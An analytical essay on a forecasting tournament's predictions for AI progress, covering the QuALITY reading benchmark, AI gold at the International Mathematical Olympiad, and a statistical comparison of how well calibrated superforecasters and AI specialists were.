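Hard questions don't usually depend on the whole text, though. Readers with unlimited time judged that a hard question needed a third or more of the passage only 26% of the time, compared with 22% for easy ones. *L-Eval* (2023), a later set of long-text tests, reviewed 202 QuALITY questions and found that most could be solved by extracting paragraphs. QuALITY therefore partly tests whether a model can find and interpret the right few paragraphs, which is easier for a machine than keeping track of a whole story.

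### The SAT-style score

The tournament question used a score that takes off a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. It is named after the SAT, the American college admissions test, which used to penalize wrong answers. A system that guesses at random among four options gets three wrong for every one right on average, so its average score is zero.

If a system answers every question and gets a share *p* right, its score is *p* − (1 − *p*)/3, or (4*p* − 1)/3. Press reports say that the tournament question settled at a score of 69.3. A system that answered every question would get that score with (3 × 0.693 + 1)/4, or about 77%, of its answers correct.

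Pang and colleagues' leaderboard has a June 2023 entry for a system called RAPTOR, used with GPT-4. It answered 69.3% of the questions correctly on the hard subset and 82.6% on the full test.

The leaderboard lists its accuracy on the hard subset as 76.2%, which would give a score of 68.3 if it had answered every question. Its actual score is a point higher because it left some questions blank, about 32 of the 1,044 by calculation. Guessing on those would have raised its accuracy to about 77% on average, which agrees with the conversion.

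People got 89.1% of the hard questions right, for a score of 85.4. These results use the majority vote of three readers per question, so a single reader would probably do a little worse.

### From 39.6 to 69.3

| Date | System | Correct, full test | Correct, hard subset | SAT-style score, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Best of the benchmark's own baselines | 55.4% | 46.1% | 28.1 |
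| May 2022 | CoLISA | 62.3% | 54.7% | 39.6 |
| June 2023 | RAPTOR with GPT-4 | 82.6% | 76.2% | 69.3 |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5, long-text version | 74.7% | 64.3% | 52.4 |
| September 2024 | RAPTOR with GPT-4o | 83.1% | 77.3% | 69.7 |
| | Human readers | 93.5% | 89.1% | 85.4 |

When the tournament opened, the record was 39.6, set by CoLISA, a system from researchers at Soochow University in China. Like the 2021 baseline, it used a search program to pick out parts of the text and a fairly small language model to choose an answer. The text was of limited help to such systems. In 2021, a model given only the question and the four options answered 43.3% of the full test correctly, 12 points less than the best model that was also given excerpts.

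The September 2024 entry is further evidence that the tournament question's deadline was 30 June. elifland's Metaculus question, which asked for the best score by January 2025, resolved at 69.7, and a tournament question with an end-of-year deadline should have resolved at the same score.

### How RAPTOR answers a question

Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) designed RAPTOR to fix a weakness in systems that search a text for the passages most similar to a question. If the question is how Cinderella reached her happy ending, such a system retrieves a few short excerpts, but no short excerpt contains the whole answer. RAPTOR also searches summaries of the text.

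1. A program cuts the text into chunks of about 100 tokens without splitting sentences.
2. A small model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar chunks, even when they come from distant parts of the text. A chunk can belong to more than one group.
4. GPT-3.5 writes a summary of each group. The program then treats the summaries as new chunks and repeats the process until it can't usefully group them any further.

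The result is a tree with the original text at the bottom and broader summaries toward the top. For each question, the program compares the question with every chunk and summary in the tree and takes the closest matches, up to 2,000 tokens or about 20 items. GPT-4 receives only these matches, which total less than half the length of the average passage. About 4% of the summaries contained small invented details, but the researchers found no noticeable effect on the answers.

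The tree accounts for little of the new record. With GPT-3 answering, RAPTOR got 62.4% on a set of practice questions, compared with 60.4% for a standard search method and 62.3% for CoLISA on the test. With GPT-4, it got 82.6% on the test. The practice and test questions differ, but not enough to explain a 20-point gap, so most of the rise came from the stronger model, as it did on MMLU.

Sarthi and colleagues also give results for a single story, where searching all three levels of the tree raised accuracy from 57.9% to 73.7%. Those percentages fit a story with 19 questions, so the improvement is three more correct answers.

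### How close the forecasts were

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the probabilities for this question but not the medians, which can be roughly estimated using the spread of the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The crowd's median of 80.6 was well above the result, and the middle half of its probability lay between 71.4 and 89.3, which matches a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the tournament's forecasters were about as uncertain, the specialists' median was about 67 and the superforecasters' about 58, or about 2 and 11 points below the result.

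If the assumed standard deviation is anywhere from 10 to 20 points, the specialists' figure stays between 66 and 68, but the superforecasters' median could be anywhere from 52 to 61. Errors look larger on this scale than in plain accuracy because each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 1.33 points to the score. The superforecasters' 11-point error is about 8 percentage points of accuracy.

Both groups expected a large rise from 39.6, and the specialists predicted nearly all of the rise that occurred. Extending the trend would have been less accurate than the specialists' forecast. The record had risen 11.5 points in five months, and at that rate it would have reached about 97 after another 25 months, well above the human score. Assuming instead that the share of wrong answers kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, the more cautious method on MMLU, gives about 75, still more than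 five points too high. Both calculations use only the benchmark's own baseline and the first serious attempt to beat it, so there was little trend to extend.

### A quiet leaderboard

Since the tournament closed, the leaderboard has gained only five ranked entries, and one of them, a small model, scored lower on the hard subset than the 2021 model that was not given the text. The leaderboard has no ranked entry for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have some of the best scores on MATH and MMLU. Companies could test those models on MATH and MMLU themselves and publish the results in launch announcements.

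Even in 2022 the leaderboard lagged behind what models could do. In November, just after the forecasts closed, Pang and colleagues added a 66.9% result for an Anthropic model, more than four points above the record on the full test. They left it unranked because the model was tested on the practice questions.

A second leaderboard, SCROLLS, which includes QuALITY among other long-text tasks, was no more active. Its best accuracy in May 2023 was 48.1%, lower than CoLISA's a year earlier. Researchers were also moving to much longer texts. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) tested ten models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about 25 times the length of an average QuALITY passage. All ten models could accept at least 300,000 tokens.

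Only the September 2024 entry, from the company Powerdrill, directly tests what a newer model would have scored. It replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, added some processing of the question, and got about 11 more hard questions right out of 1,044. A difference that small could easily be chance. This supports the forecasters, since it suggests that the missing entries would have changed little.

But the newer model still worked from the text RAPTOR retrieved, which may have limited its score. Nobody entered a top 2024 model that read the whole passage. The long-text version of GPT-3.5 could fit the whole passage but did much worse than GPT-4 with RAPTOR, so access to the full text did not make up for the weaker model. A top 2024 model that read the whole passage would probably have beaten 69.3, though the leaderboard gives no way to tell by how much.

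The estimated bell curves show how much this could matter.

| If the best score had been | Share correct | AI specialists' chance | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.3 (the actual result) | 77% | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| 80 | 85% | about 17% | about 5% |
| 85.4 (human readers) | 89% | about 8% | about 2% |

If the score had been 80, the specialists would have done slightly worse than they did on MATH, and the superforecasters would have done worse than on either MATH or MMLU. A single strong submission could have made the forecasters' best result an ordinary one. The specialists' forecast of 43.5% was good for the published record, which is what they were asked to predict, but it is weak evidence that they judged the progress of language models better on QuALITY than on the other two benchmarks.

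### The forecasts for 2030

FRI's summary doesn't include the tournament's QuALITY forecasts for 2030, but any median below 69.7 would already be too low. On Metaculus, elifland asked the same question for January 2030. The median of 11 forecasters there is 97, with the middle half of the probability between 93.1 and 98.9.

A score of 97 means getting almost 98% of the hard questions right. Even a perfect reader would find that hard, because some of the official answers appear to be wrong. The majority vote of three careful people disagreed with the official answer on 11% of the hard questions. Some of those disagreements are probably human mistakes, but *L-Eval*'s reviewers had to correct or delete some of the QuALITY questions they used because of errors in the answers. Models could learn such errors on MMLU, but they can't easily do so on QuALITY because its test answers are secret.

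The result also depends on someone submitting a better system. The leaderboard was last updated in September 2024, and if the 2030 question is resolved the same way as the 2025 one, with no new entries, the answer will be 69.7 however well models can read by then.

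## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The tournament's fourth AI question asked in what year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The median forecasts were about 2035 for superforecasters and 2030 for AI specialists, according to press reports. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The specialists had forecast an 8.6% chance of gold by then and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These were the lowest chances each group gave to the actual result on any of the four AI questions.

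### The contest

Each country sends up to six students under the age of 20, who work on six problems in algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), geometry and number theory. They have four and a half hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

On MATH, only the final answer counted, but IMO graders award points for the proof. In the last problem of the 2025 contest, students had to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

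The best arrangement uses 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal bare and covering the rest of each row with strips. It is a larger version of a pinwheel pattern on a 4-by-4 grid, where a two-by-two tile sits in the middle with four two-square tiles around it. That pattern takes five tiles, one fewer than the diagonal plan. The student also has to prove that no other arrangement of the full grid uses fewer than 2,112, which is much harder than finding the pattern. Neither company's system solved this problem.

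The top half of contestants win medals and about 8% win gold, according to Google's announcement of its result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The organizers set the cutoffs after the marking, so the score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems were and how well the students did. It was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A score of 30 would have won gold in two of those years. In 2025, 67 of 630 students, or about 11%, won gold, The Express Tribune reported.

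### What counted as winning

FRI says the question was in which year AI "will win a gold medal". Only students can win medals, so a gold-level score had to count as winning one.

Because FRI counted the July 2025 results, the question can't have required formal proofs (written in a programming language so that a computer can check every step) or open-source software. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both companies kept their systems private. FRI's decision doesn't show whether the question required official marking, because the IMO marked Google's solutions but not OpenAI's.

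A similar Metaculus question with stricter terms, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), was still open after the July 2025 results, and a later copy of the page shows an estimate of 28 August 2026. If the tournament question had also required an open-source AI, it could have resolved a year or more later, which would have made both groups' forecasts look better.

The Metaculus terms also require the system to take the most recent Olympiad, which excludes systems that have already seen the questions, as they may have on MATH and MMLU. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with similar conditions but no open-source requirement.

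### How a median of 2035 fits with a 2.3% chance by 2025

A median date doesn't by itself imply any particular chance of an early result. The simplest assumption is that the chance of a first gold is the same every year. A constant chance of 5.5% a year reaches 50% over the roughly 12.2 years from the tournament's close in October 2022 to the start of 2035. It also gives a 14% chance of gold by July 2025, six times what the superforecasters gave. For the specialists, the same assumption gives 23%, nearly three times their figure.

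Both groups must therefore have thought that gold was much less likely in the first few years than later. That view is reasonable if several advances have to come first, because the chance of success stays close to zero until most of them are in place.

The lognormal curve has this shape. It is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as one of more than twice the median. Each group's median and its chance by July 2025 are just enough to determine one such curve.

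| Gold by | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | about 0.5% | about 2% |
| July 2025 (FRI's figures) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| July 2026 | about 6% | about 18% |
| Start of 2030 | about 24% | 50% |
| Start of 2035 | 50% | about 77% |
| Start of 2045 | about 79% | about 94% |

The superforecasters' median wait of 12.2 years is four and a half times the actual wait of 2.7 years. On their curve, gold by July 2025 was as unlikely as no gold before about 2078, compared with about 2042 on the specialists' curve.

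The two curves are almost equally wide relative to their medians. The groups seem to have disagreed about when gold would come, but not about how hard the date was to predict. This is only a rough reading, because the medians are rounded to whole years, and FRI's median date and median chance of gold by 2025 may come from different forecasters.

The contest is held each July, so an AI had three chances to win gold between the tournament's close and the end of July 2025. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability averages less than 1% per contest.

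### One point short in 2024

In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, a system that could solve 54% of the geometry problems set at the Olympiad since 2000. Manon Bischoff, an editor at the German edition of *Scientific American*, wrote at the time that AI models were still "a few years" from being able to compete, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. Six months later, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad in Bath, England.

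People first translated the algebra and number theory problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A system called AlphaProof then searched for proofs, and Lean rejected any step that didn't follow. AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems, learning from each proof that passed the check. A new version of AlphaGeometry handled geometry. It paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a program that worked out what followed from them. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

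The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the contest's rules. Gowers has won an Olympiad gold medal and a Fields Medal, and Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. They gave full marks for all four problems, a total of 28 points, which was one short of the cutoff for gold.

With one more point, the AI systems might have settled the tournament's question in July 2024. The superforecasters' curve gives about a 0.5% chance of gold by that date. FRI would first have had to decide whether the attempt was fair, because the systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had four and a half hours for each set of three. People had also translated the problems for the systems.

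After this, people following the subject knew that gold was close. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no system had yet reached gold, but treated DeepMind's 2024 score as a high baseline. The tournament's forecasters had submitted their final forecasts 21 months before DeepMind achieved that score.

### Public models in July 2025

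Publicly available models scored far below the gold medal threshold. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, so that the models can't have trained on them. After the 2025 exam, it ran five leading models on the six problems. For each problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and chose the one it rated best, which human judges then graded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with about 13 points out of 42, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

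MathArena published these results just before OpenAI and Google announced their golds. The scores were probably accurate, but they were a poor guide to how well the companies' unreleased models could do. Forecasters had the same problem in 2022, when they predicted MMLU scores while GPT-4 was still unreleased. The gap between public and unreleased models was even wider here, at 22 points out of 42.

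### Two golds with different markers

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025, after the closing ceremony but before the party, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, the company said an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medalists mark each proof independently, and settled the scores once all three agreed.

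Google announced on the Monday that an advanced version of its model Gemini had also scored 35. The IMO's coordinators, who mark the students' work, had marked its solutions. Dawn (2025) reported that Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company had waited to announce its result because the IMO's board had asked laboratories not to publish until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received recognition.

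| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Cutoff for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Form of the problems | Translated into Lean by people | Original text | Original text |
| Time taken | Minutes to three days | Within the contest's limit | Within the contest's limit |
| Markers | Two mathematicians | The IMO's coordinators | Three former medalists |

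The change of method between 2024 and 2025 is at least as important as the seven extra points. Willison thought the 2025 result was much more impressive because a single model did everything within the time limit, without anyone translating the problems first. Sam Altman of OpenAI stressed that his company's model was a language model, not a system built for formal mathematics.

Both systems got full marks on five of the six problems in 2025 and none on the sixth, which gave them 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. Five of the problems were fairly easy by Olympiad standards, which by one reader's count hadn't happened in 20 years. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes solved the third problem, which is usually one of the hardest. With a more typical set of problems, the two systems might have solved only four, but the cutoff would probably have been lower too.

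### Objections to counting the result

The cutoff for gold was 35, so losing a single point would have meant silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected to OpenAI's result on these grounds. He argued that nobody could claim a medal unless their proofs were marked under the coordinators' detailed guidelines, which the IMO doesn't publish. This is a fair objection, because former medalists might overlook a small gap that would lose a point under the guidelines. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could look for gaps, but they didn't have the guidelines either.

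Even if OpenAI's result doesn't count, the tournament question resolves to July 2025, because Google's result was officially graded and came in the same month.

A second objection, which applies to both companies, is that the organizers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved, as Dolinar said (Himalaya Times, 2025). The coordinators could confirm that Google's proofs were correct, but not how the system had produced them. The time limit is also a weak constraint for a company that can run many attempts at once. If the question had required a machine to work with no more resources than a student, no one could say whether either system had passed.

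But FRI's summary mentions no limit on computing, and its other AI questions set none that would rule out a method that uses a lot of it. Undisclosed human help would be more serious, since the AI wouldn't have earned the score, but it is unlikely because two rival companies would both have had to cheat and keep it secret. The rules were also somewhat stricter the next year. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the 2026 problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit.

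Another complaint is that Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. In the comments on the $500 bet, written before the result, one reader wanted to exclude any system that had trained on past contest problems, and gave a system without such training a 30–35% chance of gold by 2026. Others thought this condition was absurd. Contestants prepare by working through past problems, and one commenter knew a medalist who had read tens of books on Olympiad geometry alone. Training on old problems is fair for AI systems too, as long as the test problems are new, as the 2025 problems were.

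The same commenters disagreed about how much a gold medal would reveal about mathematical research. A former member of South Korea's team noted that an Olympiad problem has a known solution, usually no longer than a page, while research problems have no such limit. Another commenter, with experience of both, thought the Olympiad was easier than research but not very far from it, and that the main difference was time. This commenter estimated that the hardest research problems take a hundred to a thousand times as long as an Olympiad problem. The first commenter doubted that a gold medal would mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics, because proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities.

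In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored a perfect 42 at the Olympiad in Shanghai, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

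## The size of each group's errors compared

On all four questions, the superforecasters' median forecast was further from the result than the AI specialists'.

| Question | Result | Group | Median forecast | Error of the median | Chance given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 87.8% | Superforecasters | about 50–70% | 18–38 points too low | 9.3% |
| MATH | 87.8% | AI specialists | 80% | 8 points too low | 21.4% |
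| MMLU | 88.7% | Superforecasters | about 77% | 12 points too low | 7.2% |
| MMLU | 88.7% | AI specialists | about 86% | 3 points too low | 25% |
| QuALITY | 69.3 | Superforecasters | about 58 | 11 points too low | 20.1% |
| QuALITY | 69.3 | AI specialists | about 67 | 2 points too low | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | Superforecasters | 2035 | about 9.5 years too late | 2.3% |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | AI specialists | 2030 | about 4.5 years too late | 8.6% |

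The chances in the last column come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The medians marked "about" are estimates worked back from those chances and could be off by several points. The superforecasters' median on MATH is the least certain.

According to FRI, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% over the four questions, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. Both groups gave the highest probability to the QuALITY result and the lowest to the Olympiad result. The specialists gave a slightly higher probability to the MMLU result than to the MATH result. The superforecasters gave a higher probability to the MATH result, although their median was closer on MMLU. Their range on MATH was wider, and a wider range puts more probability on results far from the median.

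A point on MATH isn't equivalent to a point on QuALITY, so the groups are better compared by how much of the actual rise from the June 2022 records they predicted. The specialists predicted about 80% of the rise on MATH and about 90% on MMLU and QuALITY. The superforecasters predicted about 60% on QuALITY, 45% on MMLU, and between none and half on MATH.

Steinhardt noted in *AI forecasting two years in* that the specialists' forecasts were also narrower than the superforecasters', with less distance between the median and the 95th percentile. Even so, the specialists gave each actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

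### Combining the four questions

The average of 24.6% should be compared with 50%, the expected average for a well-calibrated forecaster. Results land above such a forecaster's median half the time, above their 90th percentile one time in ten, and so on. The chance they gave to a result at least as advanced as the actual one is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An average near 100% would mean that the forecaster had expected far too much of AI every time.

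A well-calibrated forecaster gives the actual outcome a chance below 10% on one question in ten. The specialists did this on one of the four questions, which a well-calibrated forecaster would do about a third of the time. The superforecasters did it on three, which a well-calibrated forecaster would do about 0.4% of the time if the questions were independent.

Another way to combine the questions is to multiply the four chances each group gave. This calculation and those below that build on it use FRI's figures but are not FRI's own. The product is about 0.00003 for the superforecasters and 0.002 for the specialists, a ratio of about 65. On a typical question, the specialists therefore gave the outcome a little under three times the chance the superforecasters did.

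The products themselves are hard to interpret because multiplying four numbers below one always gives something small. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product below 0.025 half the time. A standard test devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher allows for this. If *P* is the product and *L* is its natural logarithm with the minus sign removed, a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product of *P* or less with probability

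*P* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6).

For the superforecasters, *L* is 10.4 and the bracket is about 252, so the probability is about 0.8%. For the specialists, *L* is 6.2 and the bracket is about 67, which gives 13%. By the usual 5% standard, the superforecasters' forecasts look badly calibrated, while the specialists' could just have been unlucky.

### Why the combined figures overstate the evidence

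Fisher's test treats the four questions as independent, but they weren't. GPT-4 Turbo set the MATH record, the leading system on QuALITY used GPT-4 to answer the questions, and GPT-4 accounted for most of the rise on MMLU. Anyone who underestimated GPT-4 in October 2022 was likely to miss on all three benchmarks. Later models won the Olympiad golds, but a forecaster who expected slow progress in language models would also have expected a late gold.

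A slightly different test can allow for the overlap. It converts each chance into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, adds up the four distances, and compares the total with what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. The more correlated the questions are, the more often such a forecaster gets a large total by bad luck.

| Assumed correlation between the questions | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
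|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 (in effect a single question) | 8% | 23% |

The top row differs from Fisher's figures because Fisher's test gives less weight to a string of moderate misses. Nobody can measure the correlation, since each question settles only once, but 0.5 or more seems likely because one model produced most of the three results. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters between one time in 26 and one time in 12. This is some evidence that their forecasts were systematically too low, but much weaker evidence than the 0.8% figure suggests.

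The ratio of 65 shrinks in the same way. If the four questions were effectively a single question, the right figure would be the ratio on one of them, which ranges from 2.2 on QuALITY to 3.7 on the Olympiad. Perhaps ten specialists answered, so replacing a few of them could have changed even that ratio.

The ratio also rewards optimism, but this doesn't explain the specialists' lead. The more optimistic a forecaster is, the more probability they give to a result "at least as advanced" as the actual one. Someone who had predicted 99% on every benchmark and an Olympiad gold in 2023 would have got nearly 100% on all four questions and beaten both groups, despite being wrong each time. A fairer comparison uses the probability each group put close to the actual result. On the estimated curves, multiplying the ratios of those probabilities still favors the specialists by a factor of between 60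 and 120, depending mostly on where the superforecasters' MATH median lay.

The deadline matters more. With the records from the end of 2024 (94.8% on MATH, 92.3% on MMLU and 69.7 on QuALITY), the specialists' average would have fallen from 24.6% to about 15%, and the superforecasters' from 9.7% to about 7%. Fisher's figure for the specialists would have dropped from 13% to less than 2%. Six more months of progress would therefore have made the specialists' forecasts look badly calibrated too. This comparison is a little unfair to the specialists, because people asked about December would presumably have named somewhat higher scores than people asked about June.

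### All 38 settled questions

The AI questions are a small part of the 38 that FRI has scored, which also cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate.

FRI gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the participants' scores spread. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.18 standard deviations would move a participant from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

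This is consistent with the gap on AI because the experts' overall score combines AI specialists' forecasts on AI, climate specialists' forecasts on climate, and so on. If experts do better than the generalists in one field and worse in another, the differences can cancel out in the total.

Many of the 38 questions also couldn't separate the groups. Several concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. If one forecaster gave such an event a 1% chance and another gave it 3%, a common scoring rule, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, would penalize them 0.0001 and 0.0009 points. The second forecaster thought the event three times as likely, but their scores differ by only 0.0008 points. Nearly everyone ties on such questions, so the groups can differ noticeably only on the others.

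Steinhardt wrote in August 2023 that superforecasters seemed to lag on AI benchmarks compared with other subjects. The 38 questions fit that view, as the superforecasters did about as well as the other group overall but clearly worse on AI. However, 38 questions, many of them closely related, are too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups in either direction.

FRI also divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and found that the more accurate groups weren't significantly more or less worried about catastrophe or extinction by 2100.

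### Too much optimism about climate technology

The domain experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Direct air capture, which uses machines to take carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts had expected 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

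In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI and less accurate on climate technology. With only two fields to compare, the specialists' greater optimism could be a coincidence. It could also be because people tend to enter fields they believe in, or because they hear more about their field's promising projects than about its delays.

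The same pool of participants overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI, so excessive caution about technology in general can't explain the AI errors.

A possible reason is the kind of information available in 2022. Companies announce hydrogen and carbon-capture plants years before building them, and many of those plans are delayed or fail. Public information therefore overstates progress on these technologies, but it understates progress in AI because companies keep their best models private until launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

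### The public and the pooled forecast

FRI also gave questions to a sample of the educated public, who did far worse than either group in the tournament. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at the 3rd percentile. That is about ten times the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament. Some of the difference may come from effort, because tournament participants had months to read, discuss and revise. FRI's figure covers the whole mix of questions, so it can't be used to tell whether the public would also have done worse on AI.

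The median of the participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecaster, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 84th. Taking the median helps when people err in different directions, because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low.

Most people erred in the same direction on the AI questions, so taking the median didn't correct the error. The median of all the participants who answered would also have been less accurate on these questions than the specialists' median. There were probably about three superforecasters for each specialist, so the pooled median would have been closer to the superforecasters' forecast. On MMLU, for example, it would have been between 77% and 86%, probably in the lower half. The actual result was 88.7%.

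### Two simple rules

FRI compared the participants' forecasts with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. A "no-change" rule predicts that things will stay as they are, and a trend rule assumes recent trends will continue. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The pooled median didn't beat the trend rule but probably beat the no-change rule, though FRI calls the evidence for this weak.

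FRI's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Direct air capture plants, for example, captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, and the 2022 total can't have been higher unless plants closed in between. A forecaster who assumed no change would have been almost exactly right, while the experts' forecast was 60 times too high.

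For AI, the no-change rule would have predicted the June 2022 records, which were too low by an average of 29 points across the three benchmarks. The superforecasters' average error was 14 to 20 points, and the specialists' was about 4.

FRI's own rule for extending a trend may differ from the two used here, which were already applied to MMLU and QuALITY. One continues a straight line, and the other assumes that the gap to a perfect score keeps shrinking by the same proportion over equal periods. On MATH, the share of wrong answers fell from 93.1% to 49.7% in the fifteen months between GPT-2's score and Minerva's. Two more years at the same proportional rate would have brought it down to about 18%, for a score of about 82%.

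| Benchmark | No change from June 2022 | Straight line | Shrinking gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3 | 120 (impossible) | 82 | 87.8 |
| MMLU | 67.5 | 94 | 82.5 | 88.7 |
| QuALITY | 39.6 | 97 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Average error in points | 29 | 15 (with MATH capped at 100) | 6 | |

The shrinking-gap rule's forecasts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters' and only slightly less accurate than those of the specialists, who had read the literature and argued about it for months. The rule was also easy to prefer to a straight-line projection in 2022, since a straight line can pass 100% and scores can't.

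But the rule's accuracy depends on when somebody applies it. Starting from the end of October 2022, when the tournament closed, it gives 74 on MATH, 87 on MMLU and 57 on QuALITY. The forecast for MMLU improves because Flan-PaLM had just raised the record. The forecasts for MATH and QuALITY get worse because months had passed without a new record, which makes past progress look slower. The average error rises from 6 points to 9. A forecaster who applied either rule to MATH just before Minerva came out would have done even worse, predicting about 7%, because the record had been flat.

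There was even less data for applying the rules to the Olympiad question. Assuming no change gives a forecast of no gold medal, and there was no trend to extend because the first AI scores at the contest came in 2024.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, written after GPT-4 came out, Steinhardt said that people tend to forecast by taking the current state of the art and adding whatever improvements "feel reasonable". He called this a zeroth-order forecast and thought it would be too low in a field that moves as fast as machine learning. He recommended a first-order forecast, made by measuring the past rate of progress, extending it, and then considering reasons the rate might change. The superforecasters' median on MMLU looks like a zeroth-order forecast, since it was only a point or two above the record at the time the tournament closed.

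Forecasts for later benchmarks offer some support for predicting scores by extending past trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* attributes part of the error on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, to forecasters not extrapolating its trend. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, forecasters instead overestimated the best score, expecting 88% when the result was 81%.

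## Other forecasters on the same benchmarks

In July 2022, while the tournament's participants were making their first forecasts, the median Metaculus forecasts for the record scores in June 2024 were 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU. Steinhardt noted both medians that month in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The actual records were 87.8% and 88.7%. The Metaculus forecasts were public, so a superforecaster could have copied the MMLU median and missed by less than a point, while the superforecasters' own median missed by about 12 points.

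| Forecaster | Date of forecast | MATH median for June 2024 | MMLU median for June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | July 2022 | 83% | 88% |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Mid-2022 | 80.7% | – |
| Tournament's AI specialists | October 2022 | 80% | about 86% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | October 2022 | about 50–70% | about 77% |
| Result | June 2024 | 87.8% | 88.7% |

The AI specialists had three more months of news than the Metaculus crowd and still did slightly worse. Every forecast in the table was too low on MATH, by about five points or more, so some of that error was probably hard to avoid in 2022. But the superforecasters' error on MATH was more than three times the crowd's, and on MMLU the crowd made almost no error.

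The Metaculus crowd was the right one to copy, but that was harder to see at the time. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had paid for AI forecasts on the site, described a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions there, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had overestimated the speed of AI progress. A cautious forecaster who knew of the review had a reason to forecast less than 88%.

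### Steinhardt's one-hour forecast

On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, after discussing them with his research group for an hour. His medians were 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU, and the actual results were 69.6% and 86.4%. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. His written reasoning is a good guide to what a forecaster could work out from public information at the time.

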